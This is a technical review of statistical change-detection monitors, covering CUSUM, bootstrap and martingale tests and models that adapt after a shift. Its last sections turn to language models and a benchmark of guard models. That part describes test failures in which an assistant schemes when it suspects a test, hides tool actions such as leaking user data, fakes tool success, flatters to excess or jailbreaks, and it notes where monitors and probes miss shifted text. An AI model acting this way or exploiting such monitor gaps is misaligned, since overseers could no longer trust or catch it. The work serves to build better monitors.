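The bootstrap also corrects for skewed scores, such as squared residuals. In *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009), a conventional CUSUM on right-skewed data had an interval between false alarms well above the 200-step target, while the bootstrap versions stayed within one standard error of the target.

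Another remedy is whitening, which here means subtracting what the past predicts and monitoring the residuals. If the fitted model is too simple, some correlation remains in them. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) found that this correlation made thresholds based on the residuals unreliable, while a block bootstrap with 50-step blocks accounted for it.

Whitening also weakens the signal of a lasting level shift (as in change C). The test proposed in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) looks for the whole pattern that the shift leaves in the residuals, as the test by Larsen and colleagues does. It tries every shift size and starting time, so the builder doesn't have to choose $k$. It stays fast by discarding starting times that can never again give the best fit.

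This test's advantage grew with the autocorrelation when the coefficients were known. But when they were estimated from a short normal period and the noise was strongly correlated, the test did worse than one that ignored the correlation. Assuming too few coefficients did more harm than assuming too many, which did little.

Fan and colleagues also ran the test on three telecommunications series of about 800,000 readings each. Their test reported between 2,697 and 4,030 changes per series, while the test that ignored correlation reported between 813 and 1,340. On changes that both found, their test's average delay was 2 steps instead of 29 in one series and 6 instead of 42 in another. But nobody had labelled the true changes, and the thresholds came from simulating the fitted autoregression. Some of the additional detections may be normal behaviour that the autoregression doesn't describe.

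### A threshold with a guarantee

Resampling gives an estimated false-alarm interval. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, derive a guaranteed one. They take the squared prediction errors $e_t$ of a model trained only on normal data, clip them at a limit $C$, and compute

$$\phi_t = (e_t - \mu)^2 - \sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $e_t$ on normal data. A CUSUM then adds up $\phi_t - c$. Setting its threshold to $2C^4 \ln(A)/c$ guarantees an average run length of at least $A$ steps. The errors need not be independent. It is enough that $\phi_t$ averages zero on normal data whatever happened before.

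In a simulated tracking task with $A = 5{,}000$, this monitor detected every change, after 20.5 steps on average, and raised no false alarms. By default, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos set $c = 0.4C$, although $\phi_t$ grows with the square of the errors. If $C$ is below 0.4, $\phi_t$ can never exceed $c$ and the alarm can never fire, so changing the units from metres to kilometres could disable the monitor. The monitor also misses change B, after which $\phi_t$ averages less than zero.

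The guarantee fails if large errors come in spells, because one large error then makes another more likely.

### Errors that switch between two modes

Normal driving produces such spells. A trajectory predictor forecasts where the surrounding vehicles will go, which is harder at a crowded junction than on a quiet motorway. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) studied the errors of two predictors on three datasets: NGSIM (US highways), nuScenes (mixed traffic in Boston and Singapore) and ApolloScape (dense traffic in Beijing). The errors formed a low mode and a high mode, with 6–42% of them in the high mode. Vehicle counts and speeds did not indicate which mode was active.

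The Mode-Aware CUSUM assigns each error to the mode more likely to have produced it, compares it with that mode's normal distribution, and keeps a separate sum and threshold for each mode. In simulations where the modes switched with fixed probabilities, it detected shifts after 11.2 steps on average, compared with 18.7 for a CUSUM that used one distribution for all errors. It also raised false alarms less often, about every 2,200 steps instead of every 1,200. When the mode stayed constant, the delay barely improved, from 12.3 to 11.8 steps.

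These comparisons assume that the detector knows the distribution of errors after the shift. In a separate test, withholding this knowledge lengthened the delay from 8.2 to 12.4 steps. The reported false-alarm rate in that test was about 0.035, which by Guo and Su's definition would mean one false alarm every 29 steps, far too often for use in a car.

The design can also miss a shift because it uses the error under test to choose the mode. It may therefore treat an error that a shift has enlarged as an ordinary high-mode error. If the predictor gets stuck in the high mode, each error still looks normal for that mode.

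A follow-up detector, DC-MMD, addresses this by monitoring pairs of consecutive errors, which also reflect how often the modes alternate. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) fitted a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved mode switches at random and determines the distribution of the errors. The probability of switching at each step was 0.15–0.32 on highways and about 0.9 in the densest traffic. A probability of 0.9 implies that a mode lasts about one step on average, which fits poorly with their description of a high-error mode that persists for several steps.

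DC-MMD divides the errors into blocks of 50 steps. It measures the distance between the distribution of each block's pairs and that of normal pairs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar points are within each set and between the two sets. It then subtracts an offset $\zeta$ from this distance and adds the result to a CUSUM. By Guo and Su's theorems, the detection delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with it.

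Recorded trajectories were displaced by about half a metre to create shifts with known starting times, which more than doubled the prediction error. At matched false-alarm levels, DC-MMD's detection delay was 15–35% shorter than that of the best competing method. When the detectors didn't know the distribution after the change, DC-MMD took 16.7 steps to detect it, no better than a simple CUSUM that assumed a minimum shift and took 16.4.

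The guarantee doesn't clearly cover the detector they tested. They set $\zeta$ to the average distance of normal blocks, which gives the sum no drift rather than the downward drift they claim. By Siegmund's approximation, the false-alarm interval then grows only with the square of the threshold. The delays near 17 steps are also puzzling, because a detector that decides every 50 steps would take 25 steps on average just to reach its next decision. These delays probably come from a sliding-window variant that they mention only briefly.

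### Betting against the old regime

A different kind of test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each new observation, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In that case its wealth is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one. Because the wealth is also never negative, Doob's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. A monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however often it checks. After a change the odds are no longer fair, and the wealth grows exponentially if the monitor bets well.

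*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) bets on a small network's predictions of which of two images is newer. The network sees one old and one new image in random order. If the order of the data carries no information, it is right half the time, however well it was trained. The wealth starts at 1, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, which average to 1. Reaching a wealth of 100 takes at least 13 correct predictions.

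In a test on simulated images from an aircraft taxiing as day turned to night, the monitor raised the alarm after 14 images on average, so nearly every guess must have been right. In 300 runs without a shift, it raised two false alarms, which is within the 1% limit.

The main competing method was a conformal martingale, which bets on ranks. For each new observation, it computes the share $p$ of observations so far that look at least as unusual. With ties broken at random, $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed. One fair bet multiplies the wealth by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which is 5 when $p = 0.01$ and one half when $p = 1$. The conformal martingale took 161 images on average to detect the shift and missed it in 34 of 100 runs. Giving it features from a pretrained network reduced the delay to 37 images.

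Bet size plays the same role as $k$ in a CUSUM. With Luo and colleagues' stakes, a network that guesses right less than 62% of the time loses wealth in the long run. At 60% accuracy, smaller stakes that multiply wealth by 1.20 after a correct guess and by 0.80 after a wrong one would bring it to 100 after about 230 images.

In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), Hindy, Luo and colleagues run several such bets at once to find the cause of a shift. For the taxiing aircraft, sensor noise should change the images but not the distribution of the aircraft's position on the runway, whereas a new airport should change both. They detected simulated noise after 15 samples and a new airport after 22, while conformal martingales took 38 and 63. Two monitors that each have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm can together have up to a 2% chance.

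### Fair odds when the order matters

The guessing game and the ranks are fair only if the data are exchangeable, and most sequences are not. In the running example with $\varphi = 0.9$, suppose the monitor bets that each reading has the same sign as the one before. This bet would be fair for independent readings centred on zero, but here it wins 86% of the time. With the stakes that Luo and colleagues use, the wealth would reach 100 after about 20 steps even though the distribution had not changed.

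Luo and colleagues avoid this by drawing one image at random from the roughly 30 in each taxiing run. Separate runs are plausibly exchangeable, unlike neighbouring frames. The method therefore suits repeated tasks, but it can't warn of a shift in the middle of a run.

For a continuous stream, the monitor can bet with conditional densities. Let $p$ be the old regime's model and $q$ a model of a possible new regime. The monitor multiplies its wealth by $q(x_t \mid \text{past})/p(x_t \mid \text{past})$. If the old regime continues, the expected factor is

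$$\int p(x \mid \text{past})\,\frac{q(x \mid \text{past})}{p(x \mid \text{past})}\,dx = \int q(x \mid \text{past})\,dx = 1,$$

however strongly the readings depend on each other. This replaces exchangeability with the requirement that $p$ be correct. If $p$ fits the normal data badly, the wealth can grow without any change. Skewed scores make this worse, because a few unexpectedly large values multiply together. Foo and Chang chose an additive CUSUM over a multiplicative rule for this reason.

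For change B, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.42 nats per step if $q$ is the new regime, so a monitor that starts at the moment of the change reaches a wealth of 100 after about 11 steps. Under the old regime, the logarithm falls by 1.21 nats per step. If the monitor first runs for 100 normal steps, it must recover that loss, and the alarm would come about 300 steps after the change. In the day-to-night test of Luo and colleagues, the shift began with the first test image, so their delays don't include any time spent recovering earlier losses. After 100 normal runs, their monitor would need 44 correct guesses in a row instead of 13.

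The solution is to start a new bet with a wealth of 1 whenever the old one falls below 1. In logarithms, this is a CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios. The lifetime limit on false alarms no longer holds, because endless new bets eventually produce one. But each bet has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, so at least 100 bets, and therefore at least 100 steps, pass on average before a false alarm. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) uses this argument to show that a threshold of $b$ on the log-likelihood ratio gives an average run length of at least $e^b$. The detection delay is roughly $b$ divided by the divergence of the new regime from the old.

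*Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, reports that this CUSUM with conditional densities is close to optimal on dependent data when the required time between false alarms is long. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (2025) adapts the idea to data in which each observation depends on the one before, and uses a trained network instead of explicit densities.

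Since the delay is inversely proportional to the divergence, a more informative score can shorten it more than a better way of accumulating scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) found this for detecting when a language model's text becomes false. At the same false-alarm rate, a recurrent detector was two to three times as fast as a simple CUSUM, but a non-linear classifier that scored each token separately achieved most of that gain.

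### Fixed windows and running sums

A fixed window works well for abrupt changes if its length is right. In the tracking task of Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos, a test called Scan-B compared blocks of recent residuals with blocks of normal residuals. With blocks of 10 or 20 steps, it detected the change after about 21 steps, the same as their CUSUM. Blocks of 5 were noisy and took 45 steps, while blocks of 30 took 26. Finding the best length required data from after the change, which a builder rarely has.

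Gradual changes are harder to detect with a window whose reference moves. Suppose the mean of the standardised residuals rises by 0.001 per step. A monitor that compares the last 50 steps with the 50 before them measures an average difference of 0.05, only a quarter of that difference's standard deviation, however long the drift continues. With a fixed reference, the mean of the last 50 steps rises by three of its standard deviations after about 450 steps. The CUSUM with $k = 0.115$ and $h = 13.5$ raises an alarm after about 280, ignoring noise. It hardly responds until the drift exceeds $k$, but then it adds up the excess at every step.

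That memory is a drawback when changes recur. Once a shift ends, the same CUSUM takes about 117 steps to fall from its threshold to zero, and during that time it can't show that conditions are normal again. Mode-Aware CUSUM therefore resets its sums after every alarm and resumes monitoring. With a window, an episode stops affecting the result as soon as its last affected reading drops out.

On the other hand, memory helps detect repeated episodes that are too short to detect individually. If the mean rises by one standard deviation for 5 steps out of every 10, the CUSUM with $k = 0.115$ gains about 4.4 in each episode and loses about 0.6 in each gap, so it reaches its threshold in the fourth episode. With $k = 0.5$, it loses as much in each gap as it gains in each episode.

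## Monitoring a model that adapts to the change

A CUSUM raises an alarm only if evidence of a change lasts long enough for its statistic to reach the threshold. After a change, a fixed model's errors stay larger than before until someone retrains it. But many deployed models keep learning from new outcomes, and each update shrinks the errors that a residual monitor uses to detect the change. If the errors fade before the statistic reaches the threshold, the monitor misses the change.

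A model can also adapt through its context window, without any change to its weights. Once the window of a forecaster like Chronos-2 has filled with readings from a new regime, the model's forecasts can reflect the new value of $\varphi$.

### Which errors disappear

Adaptation removes only the errors that a better fit would avoid. In the running example, a forecaster that has fully learned the new regime still has residual variance equal to the new noise variance. The table gives the residual energy per step divided by the old noise variance, so it is 1 on normal data.

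| Change | Fixed model | Fully adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.79 | 3.95 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| C, after the first step | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Change A stays easy to detect because the new regime is noisier for any model. Change B becomes easier to detect with a lower limit on the energy. Only change C becomes undetectable. So if the monitor keeps its old reference, adaptation hides only changes that leave the data about as predictable as before. If the monitor re-estimates the normal variance as it runs, A and B become undetectable too.

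### A race between learning and the alarm

Suppose a classifier's error rate jumps by $\Delta$ and stays there for $W$ steps, until the model has adapted. A CUSUM that subtracts the normal error rate and an allowance $k$ gains about $\Delta - k$ per step, so it needs roughly

$$\frac{h}{\Delta - k}$$

steps to reach a threshold of $h$. It wins the race if $W$ is longer than that.

With $h = 25$ and $k = 0.01$, the CUSUM takes about 104 steps to raise an alarm after a jump of 0.25. If the model takes 140 steps to adapt, the sum could reach 34, so the alarm fires in time. A jump of 0.50 takes only 51 steps to detect, but if the model adapts to this larger change in 40 steps, the sum peaks near 20 and then declines, so the monitor misses it.

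These burst lengths are invented, but they roughly reproduce the peaks that Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) measured on a real learning algorithm in *The Blind Spot Paradox*. Those peaks averaged about 33 for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, and 19 for a jump of 0.50.

Chance can carry the sum above or below its average path. Minato and colleagues prove that a CUSUM starting from zero misses the burst with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if

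$$h \ge W(\Delta - k) + \sqrt{\tfrac{W}{2}\ln\tfrac{W}{\varepsilon}}.$$

For the 40-step burst and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 31. The sum may still cross the threshold by chance long afterwards, but such an alarm carries no information about when the change happened.

### The experiment with an adaptive forest

The learning algorithm was an adaptive random forest, not a neural network. Its ten decision trees updated their leaves with each labelled example, and each tree had its own drift detector, which could replace it with a newer tree. The task was to decide whether the sum of two random numbers exceeded a limit, and the change raised that limit.

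At a threshold of 25, the CUSUM missed every change with a jump below 0.11, because the evidence was too weak. It missed 8% of changes with a jump near 0.33, but 96% at 0.50. A threshold of 50 detected fewer than 1% of changes at any size. A threshold of 8 worked for jumps above 0.15, but it raised far too many false alarms once the classifier also made errors in normal operation.

To find out what erased the errors, Minato and colleagues replayed each stream from the moment of the change with parts of the learning switched off. Updates inside the surviving trees accounted for 98.6% of the erased error, and the first replacement of a tree for only 0.71%. Replacing trees still made changes harder to detect. With a jump of 0.33 and a threshold of 50, the monitor detected 49 of 100 changes when the forest could not replace any trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it could replace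 them freely. This is probably because the sum was peaking close to the threshold, so losing a little evidence was enough to prevent a detection.

To set a threshold that the sum will usually cross before the model adapts to the change, the builder can simulate changes with the adapting model running, record the sum's peak each time, and set the threshold low enough that 95% of the peaks exceed it. For jumps between 0.20 and 0.40, this gave a threshold of 21.9. For jumps below 0.12, no threshold could both detect the change and keep false alarms within the limit.

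Monitors that compare two recent windows avoided the problem when there were no classification errors before the change, because they do not need evidence to build up for long. On 1,080 simulated changes in financial series of this kind, the window-based detector ADWIN found 1,063 with the adaptive forest, while a close relative of CUSUM found none. But on simulated streams with a normal level of error, another window-based test raised eight or nine false alarms per thousand steps.

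Adaptation can also cause false alarms. On one real stream from the INSECTS benchmark, the CUSUM-like monitor raised 86 alarms for one true change when it monitored the forest, and 7 when it monitored a single non-adaptive tree. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to the forest replacing trees too early, since an undertrained replacement makes its own burst of errors.

### What carries over to neural networks

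Any model that returns to its normal error rate within $W$ steps, whether or not it uses trees, limits the evidence in the same way. The simulation method for setting thresholds also carries over to other models. The bound on misses assumes errors of 0 or 1, so a forecaster with unbounded residuals would need a different term for chance.

The 98.6% figure doesn't carry over to neural networks, and neither does the finding that larger changes can be harder to detect. Minato and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, and a simple calculation suggests that gradient descent could behave differently. Suppose a forecaster learns a constant correction, and each update removes 10% of the remaining offset. A CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ monitors its standardised residuals.

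With a fixed model, an offset of 1 would trigger the alarm after about 10 steps. If the model learns, an offset that starts at 1 falls below $k$ after seven steps, when the sum has reached only 1.7, so the monitor will probably miss the change. If the offset starts at 4, the sum passes the threshold at the second step, even with learning. Each update removes the same fraction of the offset regardless of its size, so the larger shift still adds enough to the sum to trigger the alarm.

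A deep network may not follow this pattern, because its many weights interact. A model that adapts through its context could behave more like the forest, since fewer readings are enough to detect a large change. Both cases need testing on the model in question.

### A sequential test on the learner's own errors

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three pretrained neural forecasters, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on five recorded series, such as electricity use and road traffic. The forecasters' weights stayed fixed while a small adapter, a Kalman filter, learned a slope and an offset to correct each of the next 96 values they forecast. A conformal martingale monitored the same errors the adapter learned from. On exchangeable data, it would have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

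Han and colleagues created a lasting change by adding a constant to every outcome from 60% of the way through the test data onward. In all 180 runs, the martingale crossed its threshold before the change, so its first alarm could not be used to detect the change. The runs are not independent because they reuse the same five recordings. Those recordings may also contain real changes, so the early alarms may not all be false.

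A separate check was meant to protect the adapter from isolated bad outcomes. It reduced the influence of any error whose score passed a limit that only 0.1% of normal scores should exceed, and it skipped the update for scores over three times that limit. But it intervened at a median of 34% of steps on the unaltered recordings. After the lasting change, it kept treating the new outcomes as spikes, which held back the learning that would have corrected the forecasts. When outcomes were available immediately, an adapter with only this check had 1.9 times the error of an unprotected one after the change, and 8.9 times after a change three times as large.

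The premise that failed was exchangeability. Two forecasts issued one step apart share 95 of their 96 target values, so their total errors are almost the same. If the errors at single steps are independent and the forecaster is correct, the scores of forecasts $k$ steps apart have a correlation of

$$\frac{96 - k}{96} \quad \text{for } k < 96.$$

A single unusual value therefore affects 96 scores in a row, and the martingale bets on each one as if it were new evidence.

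A simulation with no change and no learning isolates this effect. The martingale crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had independent noise, as it should, but in 58 or 59 when neighbouring forecasts shared noise, as real ones do. Scoring only every 96th forecast restored the false-alarm guarantee in this simulation, but on an hourly series that leaves one score every four days.

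On the recordings, the same thinning greatly reduced the number of crossings but did not restore the guarantee, because the series have other kinds of dependence. Errors from the pretrained models without an adapter also crossed the threshold in all 45 runs. Learning can also trigger the alarm. In another simulation, the scores rose slowly because the adapter's estimate of the noise was still settling, and the alarm fired in all 60 runs. Lengthening the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps eliminated these alarms.

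### Keeping a frozen reference

The most direct remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model, one that doesn't learn, and monitor its errors. On four of the five series, the larger change raised the adapting model's average score to between 7 and 42 times its normal level for 96 steps, and then the score fell below normal. The frozen models' scores stayed at 14 to 17 times normal for at least 2,000 steps, even after the smaller change.

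Han and colleagues ran a restarting version of the betting test on every 96th frozen score. It raised an alarm within 960 steps of the smaller change in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a change. The same test on the adapter's errors raised no alarms. When run to the end of the recording, the test on frozen scores detected the change in 43 runs, but it also raised false alarms over the same stretch in 8 of the 45 unchanged runs.

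This result probably overstates how well the method would work on a shift like change C. The experiment altered the outcomes but used forecasts computed from the original readings, so the shifted values never entered the frozen models' context windows. In a live forecaster, the shifted values would enter the context window, and the errors could fade without any learning. For a model that adapts through its context, the reference may need to be a simpler model, such as an autoregression with fixed coefficients, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

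When an adapter corrects a frozen model's forecasts, the uncorrected forecasts can serve as the reference with no extra computation. A model that updates its own weights needs a second copy as the reference, which roughly doubles the computation for each prediction. Minato and colleagues instead replaced the adaptive forest with a non-adaptive one. This eliminated missed detections of large jumps, but accuracy after the largest change was about 75%, compared with 98% for the adaptive forest. Using a non-adaptive copy only for monitoring avoids that loss of accuracy.

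The reference also shows whether adaptation helps. When the adapter had to wait 96 steps for each outcome, as it would in use, it was less accurate than the frozen model in all 15 combinations of model and series. Another published adapter, ORCA, did better than the frozen model in 13 of the 15, so not all adapters fail this way.

An alarm from the reference cannot alone distinguish temporarily corrupted outcomes from a lasting change, and the two need different responses. In the delayed setting, switching to the frozen forecasts cut the error by about 30% when the outcomes were temporarily corrupted, but doubled it after a lasting change.

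### Monitoring harm instead of change

If adaptation succeeds, the builder may not want an alarm. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) compares the adapting model's average error since deployment with the original model's error on normal data. The alarm fires only when the adapting model's error exceeds the original's by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points, so successful adaptation delays it.

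When outcomes are missing, the method uses the model's uncertainty to estimate how often the model makes large errors. Updates can change the scale of that uncertainty, so the method recalibrates its cut-off after each update, using labelled normal data. On heavily corrupted photographs, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps with every adaptation method tested. It also detected the failure of a model that gave every image the same label because its learning rate was too high.

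These tests used image classifiers, and the guarantee assumes independent data, but time series data are rarely independent. Without outcomes, the monitor misses pure concept shifts, as any input-only monitor does. An average over the whole deployment also reacts slowly to failures that start late. If the error rate is 20% for 1,000 steps and then doubles, the average needs more than 330 further steps to exceed 25%.

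### Changing when the model learns, and what to log

Another option is to hold back learning until the alarm fires. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a forecaster for cloud workloads, takes a gradient step only when its average recent error exceeds a set multiple of its average error on validation data. Evidence of the change can then accumulate, but the forecasts stay poor during the delay. Early versions, which based the limit on the mean and standard deviation of the errors, never updated in any of four scenarios because the alarm never fired. Minato and colleagues propose a similar design for forests but have not tested it. Their results suggest that the design must hold back all updates, since blocking only the tree replacements still left half of the changes undetected.

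Scoring each prediction before learning from its outcome adds almost no overhead. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes this order, "test and then train", as the general scheme for detectors that monitor a learner. This order prevents the model from learning an answer before the monitor scores its prediction, but it doesn't slow the adaptation that follows, so the model may still adapt before the monitor detects the change.

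Even this order is not enough when forecasts overlap. By the time Han and colleagues' monitor scored a set of 96 outcomes, the adapter had usually learned from another set that contained 95 of them. The builder should therefore store each forecast when the model issues it and score that stored version later.

The model's weight updates can also serve as a signal. Dohnal and Bukovský (2020), in *Novelty detection based on learning entropy*, look for changes in how a predictor's weight increments behave as it learns. One version compares the size of each weight's latest change with the average and spread of its recent change sizes, then adds up the results. Logging these sizes takes little computation, but in ordinary gradient descent a large error tends to cause a large update, so the signal may fade as the errors shrink.

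The total distance that the weights have moved could give a longer-lasting signal than the size of each update. In the example with a constant correction, the updates shrink towards zero, but the correction stays at its new value. In a deep network, the weights may wander even when nothing has changed, so this distance would need its own normal range. *Learning Entropy and Spatial Adaptation Dynamics of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses update sizes in neural networks to find structure in images rather than changes in a stream.

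Finally, a monitor can track the inputs directly. Adaptation can't erase evidence of a shift in the inputs unless the model's outputs influence what it receives next, but this kind of monitor can't detect a pure concept shift, which leaves the input distribution unchanged. Minato and colleagues list input monitors as future work. Han and colleagues ran a martingale on summaries of each context window, and it crossed its threshold in all 180 runs on unaltered recordings, typically within 50 steps. Neighbouring windows overlap, as neighbouring outcomes do, and the inputs also changed quickly on their own.

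## Monitoring language models for unfamiliar text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Subtraction isn't defined for tokens, so text has no numerical residual. A density monitor computes the text's perplexity from the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. A hidden-state monitor measures how far the model's activations are from those for normal text. Both monitors need only examples of normal text.

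Many monitors of language models are activation probes, which *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) defines as classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. A probe is trained on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and scores how much a new text resembles one group rather than the other. A linear probe computes $w^\top h + b$ from the hidden state $h$. If $h$ moves at right angles to $w$, the score stays the same however far $h$ moves, so a text unlike anything in training can get an ordinary score. A probe is therefore not a shift detector, and a shift can make it fail without warning.

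### Perplexity

The perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is the exponential of its average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

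Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a short anomaly. If every token in a 100-token reply has a probability of 1/4, lowering five of them to 1/1,000 raises the perplexity only from 4 to 5.3. Lowering all of them slightly, to 1/6, raises it to 6. Perplexity also shares the general weakness of likelihood after change B, because strange text can still be easy to predict, as when a page repeats one sentence.

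### When a model scores its own output

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether the perplexity of a summarisation or translation model's output, given its input, could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. This score can miss them because the model generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its output can be fluent and have low perplexity however strange the input is. One summariser trained on BBC news often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

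Ren and colleagues proposed scoring hidden states instead. They averaged the final-layer states over the tokens of the input, fitted a Gaussian to these averages on training data, and measured the Mahalanobis distance of each new input. They did the same for outputs. Their main score, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad sample of web text. Half of a squared Mahalanobis distance is a negative log-density plus a constant, so

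$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \log p_{\text{web}}(z) - \log p_{\text{train}}(z) + \text{constant}.$$

Relative distance is thus a likelihood ratio in hidden-state space that uses web text as a guess at what unfamiliar inputs look like. The table gives AUROCs for some of their datasets.

| Unfamiliar data | Perplexity | Distance, input | Relative distance, input | Relative distance, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
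| *Summariser trained on BBC news* | | | | |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 38 other news publications | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.85 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| *English–French translator* | | | | |
| Medical text | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| IT text | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Legal text | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

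On six of the nine translation datasets, perplexity had an AUROC below 0.5, so the model was typically more confident on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. Relative distance was much better on every dataset except legal text, which no score detected. Legal text shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other set did, so it may not have been very unfamiliar.

A logistic regression trained to separate the training data from the web text had an even higher AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.997 using the input alone. But its scores for news from other publishers largely overlapped with its scores for casual dialogues, whereas relative distance placed the news between the training data and the dialogues. A builder who wants to keep summarising news from other publishers, and refuse only very different text, needs a score that separates such news from the dialogues.

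Perplexity was a reasonable guide to output quality when the input was familiar. Under distribution shift, Ren and colleagues got better results by combining perplexity with their distance score to decide which outputs to keep.

These models were trained on a narrow domain, so "unfamiliar" text is easy to define. A general-purpose model is trained on much of the web, so a background Gaussian fitted to web text would provide less contrast with its training data.

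### Text that forms many clusters

In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) found that the states of text generators do not form the single cluster assumed when fitting one Gaussian. A monitor cannot give each class its own mean either, because a text generator chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step and its inputs have no class labels.

Their alternative averages the model's next-token distributions over the whole output, which gives one distribution per text, and measures the divergence between this average and the closest one from a set of normal texts. Like any nearest-neighbour score, it works however many clusters the normal texts form. It needs only output probabilities, so it also suits models whose interface hides the activations.

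Darrin and colleagues tested shifts between related languages, such as Spanish and Catalan, and between subjects, such as news and medicine. They judged detectors partly by the quality of the translations that remained after filtering. Some detectors discarded text that the model translated well and kept text that it translated badly, which lowered the average quality. As with traffic forecasts, the size of a shift predicted poorly how much harm it did.

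### The MOOD benchmark

Developers of general-purpose assistants worry less about unusual subjects than about unforeseen misbehaviour. The usual safeguard is a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe. It is hard to test a guard model on a new type of failure, because developers train these models on vast safety datasets and soon add any published failure to those datasets.

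Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid this problem by training their own guard models on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD, provides 85,164 labelled conversations, with prompts from an existing dataset and responses, written by a language model, that show varying degrees of harmful intent. A second set of 533,620 examples is used to train general instruction-following. Neither set is meant to contain any of the seven failures in the test. When a language model searched a sample of the training data for these failures, it usually flagged under 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives. The underlying models' pretraining data may still have included descriptions of such failures.

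Four of the test sets contain unusual prompts:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training;
- missing tools, where the assistant pretends that a nonexistent function exists or that a failed call succeeded;
- hidden tool use, where the assistant conceals an action, such as sending a user's data to a third party;
- insecure code, where the assistant answers a programming question with vulnerable code.

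The other three sets have ordinary prompts but unusual responses. In the scheming set, the assistant's reasoning shows that it suspects a test and plans for a malicious outcome later. In the sycophancy set, it is extremely flattering to the user, and in the controlling set, it tries to direct the user's life.

Feng and colleagues tested four types of detector for unfamiliar text:

- An ensemble takes the highest score from five guard models, which ought to disagree about unfamiliar conversations.
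- A perplexity detector is a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations, and it scores the user's messages as well as the assistant's.
- A Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to a guard model's final-layer states for safe conversations.
- An instruction-tuned model rates, in response to a prompt, how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable.

To combine a detector with a guard model, they added the scores:

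$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{detector}}.$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the unseen failures did not influence this choice. Every method used a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

### How much the detectors add

Adding perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to guard models built on the open model Gemma 2 9B raised average recall, the share of failures detected, from 39% to about 45% (45.7% in the main results and 44.8% in an appendix). This average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard models caught 91% with or without the added measures. For the seven unseen failures alone, the main results imply that recall rose from 31% to 39%.

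| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unusual prompts* | | | | |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| *Unusual responses* | | | | |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
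| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

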